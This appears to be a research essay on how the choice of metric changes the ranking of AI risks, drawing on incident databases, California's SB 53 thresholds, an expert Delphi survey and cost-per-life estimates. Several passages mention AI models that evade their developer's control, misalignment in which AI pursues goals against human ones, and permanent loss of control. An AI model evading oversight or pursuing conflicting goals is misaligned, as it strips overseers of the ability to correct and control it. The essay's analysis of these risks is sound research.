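A funder who followed these counts would spend first on preventing fraud. The whole database supports the same priority. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify the database's records, malicious actors caused 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 incidents they caused, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Engineered pandemics have no category in the table, so safeguards against them would get no funding.

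Atherton warns readers not to treat the categories as measures of how often harms occur. In the May–July batch, for example, he found reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, then searched the local press for earlier cases. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 political incidents come from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Without them, political misinformation would have fallen from second place to a tie for sixth. The jump in robotaxi and robot incidents also partly reflects a systematic search.

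The entries also differ greatly in severity. One describes scammers who used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to ask its owners for a vet's fee. Another concerns a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part.

### Weighting incidents by who is harmed

*AI Harmonics* offers a different ranking, based on 816 expert annotations of incidents in AIAAIC, another public repository. Each annotation links a kind of harm to a group it affected. The framework ranks these groups by how serious harm to them is. The published example ranks nine groups, from artists and content creators (1) to vulnerable groups (7), government (8) and the general public (9).

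The score for each kind of harm is the area under a curve that plots these ranks against the cumulative share of annotations. With nine groups, it simplifies to:

score = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) / 9

If half the annotations for a harm concern workers (rank 5) and half concern the general public (rank 9), the average rank is 7 and the score is 0.72. The table shows six of the nine kinds of harm. The last column follows from the formula, since reversing the order of the groups changes any score *s* to 1 − *s*.

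| Kind of harm | Published score | Score with the groups in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Psychological | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Human rights violations were the most frequent harm in the data but tie for sixth by this score. Political and economic harms rank first because they mostly affect the general public and government. A funder who switched from frequency to this score would move money from, say, preventing wrongful arrests to protecting elections.

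The published order of the groups is only an illustration, and users can choose their own. Small changes to the order hardly affect the results, since the rankings of harms still had a correlation of at least 0.97 after up to five random swaps of neighbouring groups. But larger changes matter a great deal, and political and economic harms can score anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86 depending on the order.

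The formula also has two weaknesses. Averaging the ranks treats the steps between them as equal, which ordinal scales are meant to avoid. The formula also leaves out the number of incidents, so a kind of harm with a single annotation, for one trivial incident affecting the general public, would score 0.94 and rank above every category in the data.

Analysts can instead rate the harm itself, as the MIT tracker does by scoring each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on several types of harm. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm each. Their agreement was 0.31, usually called "fair", on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more. The sample is small, but it suggests that the severity of an incident is hard to judge even when reviewers read the same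 reports.

Rating the incidents in a database cannot account for harms that were never entered. Only one incident in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. Pollution from a power plant that supplies many data centres is hard to record as an AI incident because it has no single date or system to blame.

Incident databases still have an advantage over forecasts because they rest on reported events. They can reveal problems that nobody predicted, and they often show what went wrong. One of Atherton's entries describes a robotaxi that drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept away, which gives engineers a specific situation to test. Once analysts remove duplicates, the counts can also provide a minimum for the true number of harms. The databases are therefore more useful for working out how to fix a known problem than for deciding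 which problem deserves the most money.

### The price of a death in California law

Legal thresholds have almost the opposite bias, since they leave out common harms and focus on disasters. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, regulates developers of the most advanced AI models. The law's text, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An analysis by the California Assembly specifies that the damage means damage to property or its loss.

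Dividing the two numbers gives an implied price:

$1 billion / 50 casualties = $20 million per casualty

According to the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill set the casualty threshold at 100 people, with the same $1 billion threshold for damage. That implied a value of $10 million per casualty, which doubled to $20 million when the casualty threshold was lowered. The US transport department's value for preventing one death, $14.2 million, is between these two figures.

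Nothing suggests that legislators meant these thresholds to put a dollar value on a life, and the law doesn't apply them that way. A metric that valued each casualty at $20 million would add the two kinds of harm together, but the law tests them separately. It also counts a serious injury the same as a death. This table shows the consequences for invented events, assuming each involves a frontier model in a way the law covers.

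| Event | Total at $20 million per casualty | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| An attack seriously injures 51 people | $1.02 billion | Yes |
| An attack kills 50 people and destroys $1 billion of property | $2 billion | No |
| A million separate frauds cost $10,000 each | $10 billion | No |
| 500 people die in separate incidents | $10 billion | No |
| A pandemic kills 100 million people | $2,000 trillion | Yes |

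The first event crosses the threshold although the second is clearly worse. A developer also can't use the threshold, or the top category of a risk matrix, to decide which of two qualifying risks to reduce first, even though the last event is about two million times as large as the first at this price.

### Harms that never reach the threshold

The law's "single incident" requirement excludes the most harm. If one in 10,000 of the estimated four million harmful chatbot responses to Americans in 2025 contributed to a death, that would be 400 deaths, eight times the number in the law, but in 400 separate incidents. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a broader definition in an earlier version of the bill. It included harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", which might have covered a coordinated fraud with a million victims.

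Distress, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to elections also fall outside the definition, whatever their size, because they are neither physical injuries nor damage to property. The cause of the harm matters as well. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists examples that count, including help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. It also notes exclusions for publicly accessible information and lawful activity by the federal government. A defective credit-scoring system could harm millions of people without involving a frontier model.

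The threshold also sets no numerical minimum for probability, so lawyers could argue about whether a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic, as in the earlier example, is "foreseeable and material", however many people the pandemic would kill.

Other rules have similar gaps. Mengesha and colleagues say that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, also applies to only a handful of developers, and covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. The EU's AI Act reaches further. It requires companies that provide or use high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office. But its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious, and nobody has to combine or publish the reports. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose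 AI asks providers to monitor their models after release but doesn't specify how to analyse the results. No implied price can be calculated for the company framework mentioned earlier, because it leaves "severe harm" undefined.

Casualties and property damage make sense as a legal threshold because a court can count or estimate them much more easily than it can measure lost wellbeing. A developer therefore can't avoid its duties by choosing a convenient metric. A high threshold also spares companies from filing a catastrophic risk assessment for every faulty product. Other laws already cover fraud, dangerous cars and discrimination, but compensation after the fact works badly when a disaster's costs exceed everything the developer owns. On this view, SB 53 can reasonably ignore smaller harms, as long as policymakers don't treat its threshold as a list of the harms that matter.

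Legislators could cover repeated small harms by counting casualties across incidents, for example all those linked to one model in a year. The 400 hypothetical chatbot deaths would then exceed a limit of 50. Such a rule would need much better data, because someone would have to report each death and establish the model's role in it. Abraham and colleagues recommend extending the EU's reporting duty to every type of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. They also want reports to describe how the system was deployed, which would help regulators compare the number of harms with the amount of use.

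## Do expert rankings of AI risks depend on the question asked?

Surveys can fill some of the gaps in incident counts and legal thresholds, because experts can rate risks that no database has recorded and no law covers. But their rankings still depend on the question asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts mentioned earlier, ranks the same 24 risks in several ways. Some risks stay near the top of every list, while others move a long way. For example, competitive racing between AI developers or states ties for first on one list and comes no higher than seventh on another.

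### How the survey worked

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons in between. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts finished all of them.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they spread 100 points over five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for a business-as-usual scenario and for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey, defines the levels for ten kinds of harm, four of which are shown in the table.

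| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most | Contained leak of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million |
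| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse | Global loss of privacy |

The other six kinds of harm are toxic content, discrimination, violations of rights, and damage to infrastructure, property and the environment. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level any of those harms reached. An attack that kills two million people therefore scores 5 whether or not it also destroys a trillion dollars of property.

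This rule avoids adding deaths to dollars, but it gives more weight to whichever kind of harm reaches the high levels most easily, which is often financial loss. The US transport department values a death at $14.2 million, which makes a $100 billion loss as bad as about 7,000 deaths, yet this scale rates the loss as catastrophic and the deaths as only severe. One expert objected that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, this would count as a catastrophe even in a future that was good overall.

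### Average severity or chance of catastrophe?

The paper's list of the most severe risks uses mean severity, the average of the five levels weighted by the points each level received. The table compares a worked example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* with an invented risk that has the same mean.

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
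| Published example | 20% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 2.55 |
| Invented risk | 40% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 20% | 2.55 |

The invented risk is four times as likely to be catastrophic, but less likely to cause at least substantial harm (45% compared with 50%). The mean doesn't show this because it treats every step on the scale as equal. A funder who counts expected deaths would worry far more about the invented risk.

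The real answers show the same pattern. The next table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. Its last column gives the average severity of the non-catastrophic outcomes, (*m* − 5*p*)/(1 − *p*), where *m* is the mean severity and *p* is the chance of catastrophe.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | Mean severity without a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
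| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 3.08 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 3.09 |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 3.19 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 3.13 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 3.21 |

The five risks appear in exactly opposite orders in the last two columns. This is partly arithmetic, because when means are nearly equal, a risk with a lower chance of catastrophe must have worse ordinary outcomes. Even so, a funder who wants to prevent catastrophes would start with dangerous capabilities, while one who expects to avoid them and wants to limit the remaining harm would start with false information.

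False information ranks fifth by mean severity but no higher than eighth by chance of catastrophe. Misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones, is outside the top five by mean severity but overtakes false information by chance of catastrophe, at about 17%. Governance failure (14%) and environmental harm also overtake false information. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a news report on the study, gives environmental harm 17%. The online charts described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* sort risks by chance of catastrophe by default, so their users will see a different order from readers of the paper's table.

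Both measures come from the same answers by the same experts, so a difference between them must come from the metric. But many of the risks are too close to rank with confidence under either metric. Only 0.05 points separate the top five by mean severity. Racing and power centralisation swap places between the two lists, but a rough calculation from their published 95% intervals (12.0% to 21.6% and 12.1% to 24.8%) gives only a 63% chance that power centralisation has the higher average. The gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is more certain, at about 2.6 times its standard error.

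The paper does not report a rank correlation between the two lists. Of the ten possible pairs among its top five risks, three tie on mean severity, six keep their order and one reverses. These five are a poor guide to the other 19, because the researchers selected them for their similar, high scores.

### What remains after mitigation

Experts expected pragmatic mitigations to reduce the severity of every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on average. The drop in their estimates of the chance of catastrophe varied widely between risks. The table shows seven risks. Its figures for environmental harm under business as usual and for false information with mitigations come from PPC Land.

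| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 | 29% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |
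| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 6 | 45% |

Environmental harm is level with misalignment and racing without mitigations, but well above both once mitigations are in place. Inequality and unemployment, at 11% with mitigations, is also above both. One expert expected data centres and large models to keep consuming energy whatever anyone did. Another thought AI developers could easily calm the race between them, for example by jointly owning an insurance company that set minimum safety standards, but was less sure about races between countries.

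Whether a funder should rank risks by how much remains after mitigation or by how much mitigation reduces them depends on what others will do. If governments and companies will adopt these mitigations anyway, extra money should go towards the remaining risk, and environmental harm ties for first place. If the mitigations will happen only if the funder pays for them, the reduction matters more, and racing ties for first while environmental harm comes last of the seven. These two rankings put eight of the 21 pairs of risks in opposite orders, while the rankings before and after mitigation reverse only one pair, with five ties.

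The scenarios use the same severity scale, so the changes between them come from different assumptions about the facts, not from a new metric. The falls are also hard to interpret. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* offers three explanations for why the biggest risks fell most: they may be easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or they may have had further to fall. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also described the mitigations only briefly, so each expert may have imagined different policies.

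### What worries experts most

The survey also asked all the experts to choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most over the next five years. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), dangerous capabilities (21.6%), and loss of consensus reality, where people no longer agree on basic facts (also 21.6%).

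Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, was eighth on this list but 20th by severity. The severity scale may be a poor measure of what worried the experts. One expert who chose overreliance argued that it develops silently and becomes very hard to reverse, and a scale that covers only five years gives little weight to that.

But the people answering also changed. All the experts could choose overreliance as a top concern, while only those who claimed expertise in it, at most 111, rated its severity. The researchers suggest that people may worry more about well-known risks outside their own field. Comparing both answers from the experts who rated severity would help separate the effect of the question from the effect of who answered it.

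Using different experts for each risk also affects the severity rankings. Only 34 people rated environmental harm, compared with up to 125 for misalignment. If specialists in one field are more pessimistic than specialists in another, the risk they rate will rank higher even if everyone uses the same metric. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but those tournaments counted only events that killed at least about 800 million people, so both the forecasters and the threshold were different.

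The top-concern list also depends on how the researchers divided up the risks. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are closely related, and a single category covering both would have come first unless more than 78% of the experts who chose loss of consensus reality had also chosen disinformation. Splitting weapons from cyberattacks could have pushed both down the list.

### Are all catastrophes equally bad?

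The researchers warn that the same level may represent different amounts of harm in different columns of the scale. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which counts as catastrophic, might be closer in harm to 100 million deaths than to the one million at that level in the physical column. This could easily change the ranking. Weapons and cyberattacks have a 21% chance of catastrophe and power centralisation 18%, so power centralisation has the greater expected harm if its catastrophes are on average at least 17% worse (21/18 = 1.17). Nobody can compare how bad such different disasters are that precisely.

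The experts' comments show that they applied the scale in different ways:

- **Single events or totals.** One comment puts the catastrophic threshold for fraud at $20 billion a year, apparently because five such years add up to $100 billion. An expert who considered only single disasters would have given fraud a much lower score.
- **Direct or indirect harm.** One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe products. Another gave lack of transparency a low score because its effects belonged under other risks.
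- **The default.** Some formulas for estimating kidney function overestimate it in certain patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant. An expert asked whether to count all the resulting deaths, or only those beyond what would happen if doctors relied on a costly blood test that many of these patients couldn't get.

The financial column also has no level for a loss of $50 billion. In a pilot, the researchers found that some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, so they raised the catastrophic threshold to $100 billion, but they didn't change the upper limit for severe losses.

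### Why AI welfare has no place in the ranking

One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems, if they can suffer. None of the ten kinds of harm covers this. The researchers told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it for AI systems, but many found this difficult. Some thought about harm to AI systems, while others thought about harm to people who wrongly believe that AI systems can suffer. The researchers left this risk out of their main charts and warn that its low scores don't show that experts consider it unimportant. They also say the survey probably undercounts harm to animals.

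A better column would solve only part of the problem. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that AI welfare would be no problem at all, but thought that otherwise the suffering might be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming in history. Even if the expert assigned all the remaining probability to "catastrophic", the mean severity would be 1.00, the lowest possible score. Expected suffering could still be enormous, because that measure has no maximum.

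### From risks to interventions

The survey didn't cover which mitigations work, what they cost or what side effects they have, so its rankings of risks are not rankings of the programmes that address them. Suppose two programmes cost the same. One removes a hundredth of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, and the other removes a fiftieth of the chance from false information. The first lowers the probability by 0.22 percentage points and the second by 0.26, so the second is better if the catastrophes are equally bad.

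Differences in how well programmes work will probably matter more than differences in the size of the risks. The highest chance of catastrophe in the survey, 21.5%, is less than five times the lowest, whereas in health and safety the cost of saving a life has varied by a factor of thousands. If, for illustration, the chance of catastrophe typically varies by a factor of 1.4 between risks and the share of a risk that a dollar removes typically varies by a factor of ten, the reversal formula implies that ranking programmes by the size of the risks they address would put about 45% of pairs in the wrong order, close to the 50% expected from a random ranking. The true share could be lower if the biggest risks are also the easiest to reduce, or if one measure reduces several risks at once.

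The survey is more useful for deciding who should act. For nearly all the risks, experts rated AI users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. They also judged that the main dangers differ by industry, with fraud especially serious for banks and loss of privacy for hospitals. A bank regulator could reasonably prioritize different risks from a national government. The researchers propose another Delphi study to rate how effective and practical each mitigation is.

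## Does AI risk reduction still come first if only people alive today count?

Many arguments for putting AI risk first depend on the enormous number of people who could live in the future if humanity survives. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who already exist count, so those arguments fail. Human extinction would still kill about eight billion people, so even a small reduction in its probability could save many lives. Whether reducing AI risk is the cheapest way to save lives depends on how much each dollar spent lowers the risk.

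### The cost of saving a life today

If extinction would kill everyone alive, then:

cost per expected death avoided = spending / (population × reduction in the probability of extinction)

In 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland used this formula to compare several causes while counting only present lives. For AI, he took the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk this century. He combined it with an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, that another $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1%. Lifland assumed 30 years of spending and treated the 1% as a share of the risk, so the probability would fall by 0.1 percentage points:

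$3 billion / (8 billion × 0.001) = $375

GiveWell estimated that saving a life through global health work cost $4,500, 12 times as much. The table shows what happens to the order if every kind of risk reduction costs more than Lifland thought.

| Cause | Lifland's estimate | 10 times the cost | 100 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 | $3,750 | $37,500 |
| Biological risk | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
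| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| Global health | $4,500 | $4,500 | $4,500 |

AI risk reduction stays just ahead of global health at ten times the estimated cost and falls far behind at a hundred times. If the cost estimate is ten times too low for AI alone, AI drops to third place, behind biological risk and nuclear war. Lifland considered his inputs so weak that he treated causes within a factor of 10 to 100 of each other as roughly equal. The switching value of 12 is inside that range. He concluded that strongly prioritising existential risk may require caring about future people.

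The biological estimate is even weaker than the one for AI. Lifland started from a published estimate that spending $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk, which works out to about $104,000 per life under the formula. He cut this to $1,000 because the source called its estimate conservative and because the same work would prevent smaller pandemics.

A funder who counts expected deaths can doubt the $375 figure and still put AI risk reduction first. If the figure has a one-in-12 chance of being right, and the money otherwise achieves nothing, AI risk reduction costs $4,500 per expected death avoided, the same as global health. If the chance is higher, AI risk reduction costs less. A funder who wants to be fairly sure of saving someone should still choose global health.

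Counting life-years narrows the gap. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an earlier estimate of this kind, gives a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so the average person would lose 32.5 years if everyone died tomorrow. The bednet evaluation described earlier assumed that each death prevented saves 50 years of life. On these figures, AI risk reduction costs about $12 per life-year and global health about $90, which makes AI risk reduction about 8 times as cost-effective instead of 12.

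The timing of extinction matters more. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone alive today has exactly 32.5 years left and that extinction is equally likely in any year of the next century. It would then most likely come after they had all died, so the average loss is only 5.3 years per person. AI risk reduction would cost $71 per life-year, barely less than global health. If extinction would instead come within ten years, the average loss is 27.5 years and the cost per life-year is $14. People who hold a person-affecting view therefore have much more reason to put AI risk reduction first if they expect dangerous AI soon.

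### Would it pass a government's cost-benefit test?

Governments usually compare the cost of saving a life with a fixed value, not with the cheapest alternative. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this test to a package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war give a combined risk of 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is then about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. (Lifland had assumed a 40% chance of nuclear war. Ord's 5% would raise his cost per life for nuclear war from $1,250 to $10,000.)

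Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the probability of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each at $7 million, the bottom of the transport department's range for 2021, and discount the total at 7% for ten years:

181,500 × $7 million / 1.07^10 = $646 billion

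About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, so the benefit to them is about $517 billion. The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test even on a person-affecting view. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. If each life is also valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the ratio exceeds 20.

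With the cautious inputs, a change of metric can determine whether the package's benefit covers its cost. At $100,000 per QALY, Shulman and Thornley calculate a benefit of $412 billion, which only just covers the cost. At $50,000 per QALY, a limit that American researchers often cite, the same formula gives $206 billion, which does not. At that lower value, the benefit would cover the cost if the package reduced the risk by 0.5 percentage points.

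The test also provides little evidence about AI by itself. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, about 3% of the costs they list, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk. Most of the money would go to pandemic defences, which they think are worth buying even if the worst threat is another pandemic like COVID-19. Nobody can check the AI spending against a past disaster in the same way.

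### Good value at home, poor value abroad

The package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, well below the $7 million limit. It would also protect people in other countries. Reducing the probability of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points avoids five million expected deaths worldwide, at $80,000 each, which is 18 times GiveWell's figure of $4,500. If the reduction is 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000 per death avoided, but global health programs still save lives for less.

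A project can pass one test and fail the other because the value of a statistical life measures how much Americans will pay to protect themselves, while $4,500 is the cost of saving someone in a poor country who still lacks cheap protection. A government spending its citizens' taxes on their safety can reasonably use the first figure, but a donor who counts everyone equally should care about the second.

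A $10 billion AI programme would pass the American test if it cut the probability of a global catastrophe by 0.0016 percentage points. To save lives as cheaply as GiveWell's charities, it would have to cut the probability by 0.044 percentage points, nearly 30 times as much. Those charities would run out of their cheapest opportunities if they spent $10 billion at once, so the comparison with them is fairer for a donor's next million dollars than for a national budget.

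### How much would a selfish country spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asks what share of income people should spend to reduce this risk if they care only about themselves. His main scenario has a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year of GDP would remove half of the removable part. He values each life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption.

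In this scenario, the model's optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran ten million simulations with different inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

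These recommendations look too high even if a life is worth $10 million. At the current GDP of about $85,000 per person, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. Lowering everyone's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 per person. The model appears to mix units, measuring the value of life in years of consumption but income and spending in ten-year periods. With consistent units, the first dollar spent in the main scenario buys only about 40 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend is zero.

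Jones also gives a rougher calculation that supports spending less. He assumes that 1% more spending would reduce the risk by at least 0.01% of its level, an elasticity of 0.01. The best total is then roughly 0.01 × 1% × $10 million = $1,000 per person. Spread over ten years and 330 million Americans, that is $33 billion a year, or about 0.1% of GDP. The elasticity is a guess, but Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that safety spending is close to 0% of GDP, so even this would be a large increase.

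Growiec and Prettner find that a social planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even under very optimistic estimates of it. But their planner cares about consumption indefinitely far into the future, and the payment buys complete safety. Their result is therefore an estimate of what safety would be worth, and it doesn't establish how much anyone should spend on programmes that might fail.

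### Does the spending reduce the risk?

Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of possible methods, calls randomised trials impossible and recommends direct estimates only as a "maybe". In a 2025 discussion, *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel says that estimates for AI safety go out of date quickly. A line of research can fall out of fashion within a few years, and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one party. By comparison, one of the studies behind GiveWell's estimates took eight years.

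Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. In the model, this lowers the probability of permanently losing control of AI from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting estimate. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received over 18 months. If loss of control killed everyone, a fall from 25% to 14% would avoid 880 million expected deaths. But Gan built the scenario from other people's judgments about risk, so it can't show that safety research works this well. He also notes that safety research can make AI more capable, so some of it could increase the danger.

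Higher estimates of the risk make AI safety look cheaper. Replacing Ord's 10% with 25% or 75% would cut Lifland's $375 to $150 or $50, as long as $3 billion still removed 1% of the risk. It may remove less if the risk is high because the problem is hard. *What Is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* points out that AI could also make malaria donations less valuable, since a child saved from malaria gains fewer years if AI soon kills everyone, and the donation may prove unnecessary if AI soon helps to end the disease.

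*Introducing Impact List* describes a website that ranks philanthropists and has the newest estimate of cost per life. In July 2026 its figure for AI existential risk was $137 per life saved. The estimate covers the next 100 years and defines a life as 80 QALYs. It includes people not yet born, so it is not a strict present-lives estimate. The site's creator relied heavily on language models for the research and calls the estimates very uncertain. A commenter compared the figure with another evaluator's estimate of about $170 per life for policy work on food supplies after a global disaster. AI's lead over other catastrophe work may therefore be small.

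Diminishing returns would raise the cost of further progress. A comment on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* recommends assuming that each doubling of total effort removes the same amount of risk. Under that assumption, the cost of averting one more death rises in proportion to total past spending. If that cost was $375 in 2022, AI safety would lose its lead over global health once cumulative spending reached 12 times its 2022 level. But returns may not have fallen steadily. Gan cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that safety researchers can now achieve much more because they have better models to work with.

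### What do future generations add?

If future people count and only extinction would prevent their lives, AI risk reduction can be much less effective and still match global health. At a hundred times Lifland's cost, the two would tie if the future lives at stake were worth about seven times as much as everyone alive today. In Jones's model, counting just one future generation the size of the present population raises the recommended spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. If the model used consistent units, the recommendation would rise from zero to about 5%.

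Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that high risk makes the future worth less. Suppose every century has a 20% risk of extinction. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last five centuries, including this one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk therefore adds 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 expected centuries. If the risk is 1% per century, survivors can expect 100 centuries, and removing a tenth of this century's risk also adds 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. In this model, even removing all of this century's risk adds only one century.

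*Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* describes a second paper by Thorstad, who argues that common estimates exaggerate the value of the future by many orders of magnitude because they omit later risks and risks from other sources, and use unrealistically large population figures. These objections hardly affect the $375 estimate, because it leaves out future people.

The main reply to Thorstad is that humanity may be in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall permanently. If it fell to 0.1% per century after this one, survivors could expect to last another 1,000 centuries. Cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth would then add an expected 20 centuries, 200 times as much as before. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon, which is a disagreement about facts rather than values. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*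 replies that a doomed civilisation could still create immense value before it ends. It also appeals to a small chance of infinite value, but that argument is too strong because it would let almost any far-fetched possibility outweigh everything else.

Shulman and Thornley object on political grounds to using these larger numbers. They argue that a government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations would demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund projects that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation, only as far as present citizens are willing to pay for them.

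Counting future people may also change the comparison with global health less than it seems, because children saved from malaria can have children of their own. Alexandrie and Eden argue in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?* that this keeps preventing extinction from being uniquely valuable in standard population models. Suppose each future generation is proportional to the number of people alive today. Saving 1% of the population then makes every later generation 1% larger, and lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point does the same in expectation. Counting the future multiplies both benefits equally, so AI's lead over global health stays the same as it was for present lives, whether that was 12 times or some other figure. If limited land or resources hold the population near a ceiling, the extra people saved from malaria eventually make no difference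 to its size, but extinction still reduces it to zero, so AI's lead grows with every generation counted.

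## Should advanced AI be delayed? How the answer turns on the metric

Spending on AI safety rarely does harm, even when it is poor value, but delaying advanced AI can save some lives and lose others. If companies hold back superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything), researchers gain time to make it safe, but people keep dying of diseases it might have cured. Two people who agree about how risky it is and what it could cure can still disagree about whether a delay would do any good, because one counts the lives of people alive today and the other counts humanity's whole future.

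### When would a launch lengthen people's lives?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out the best date to launch superintelligence on a person-affecting view. Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning about existential risk, compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 62 million people die each year, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

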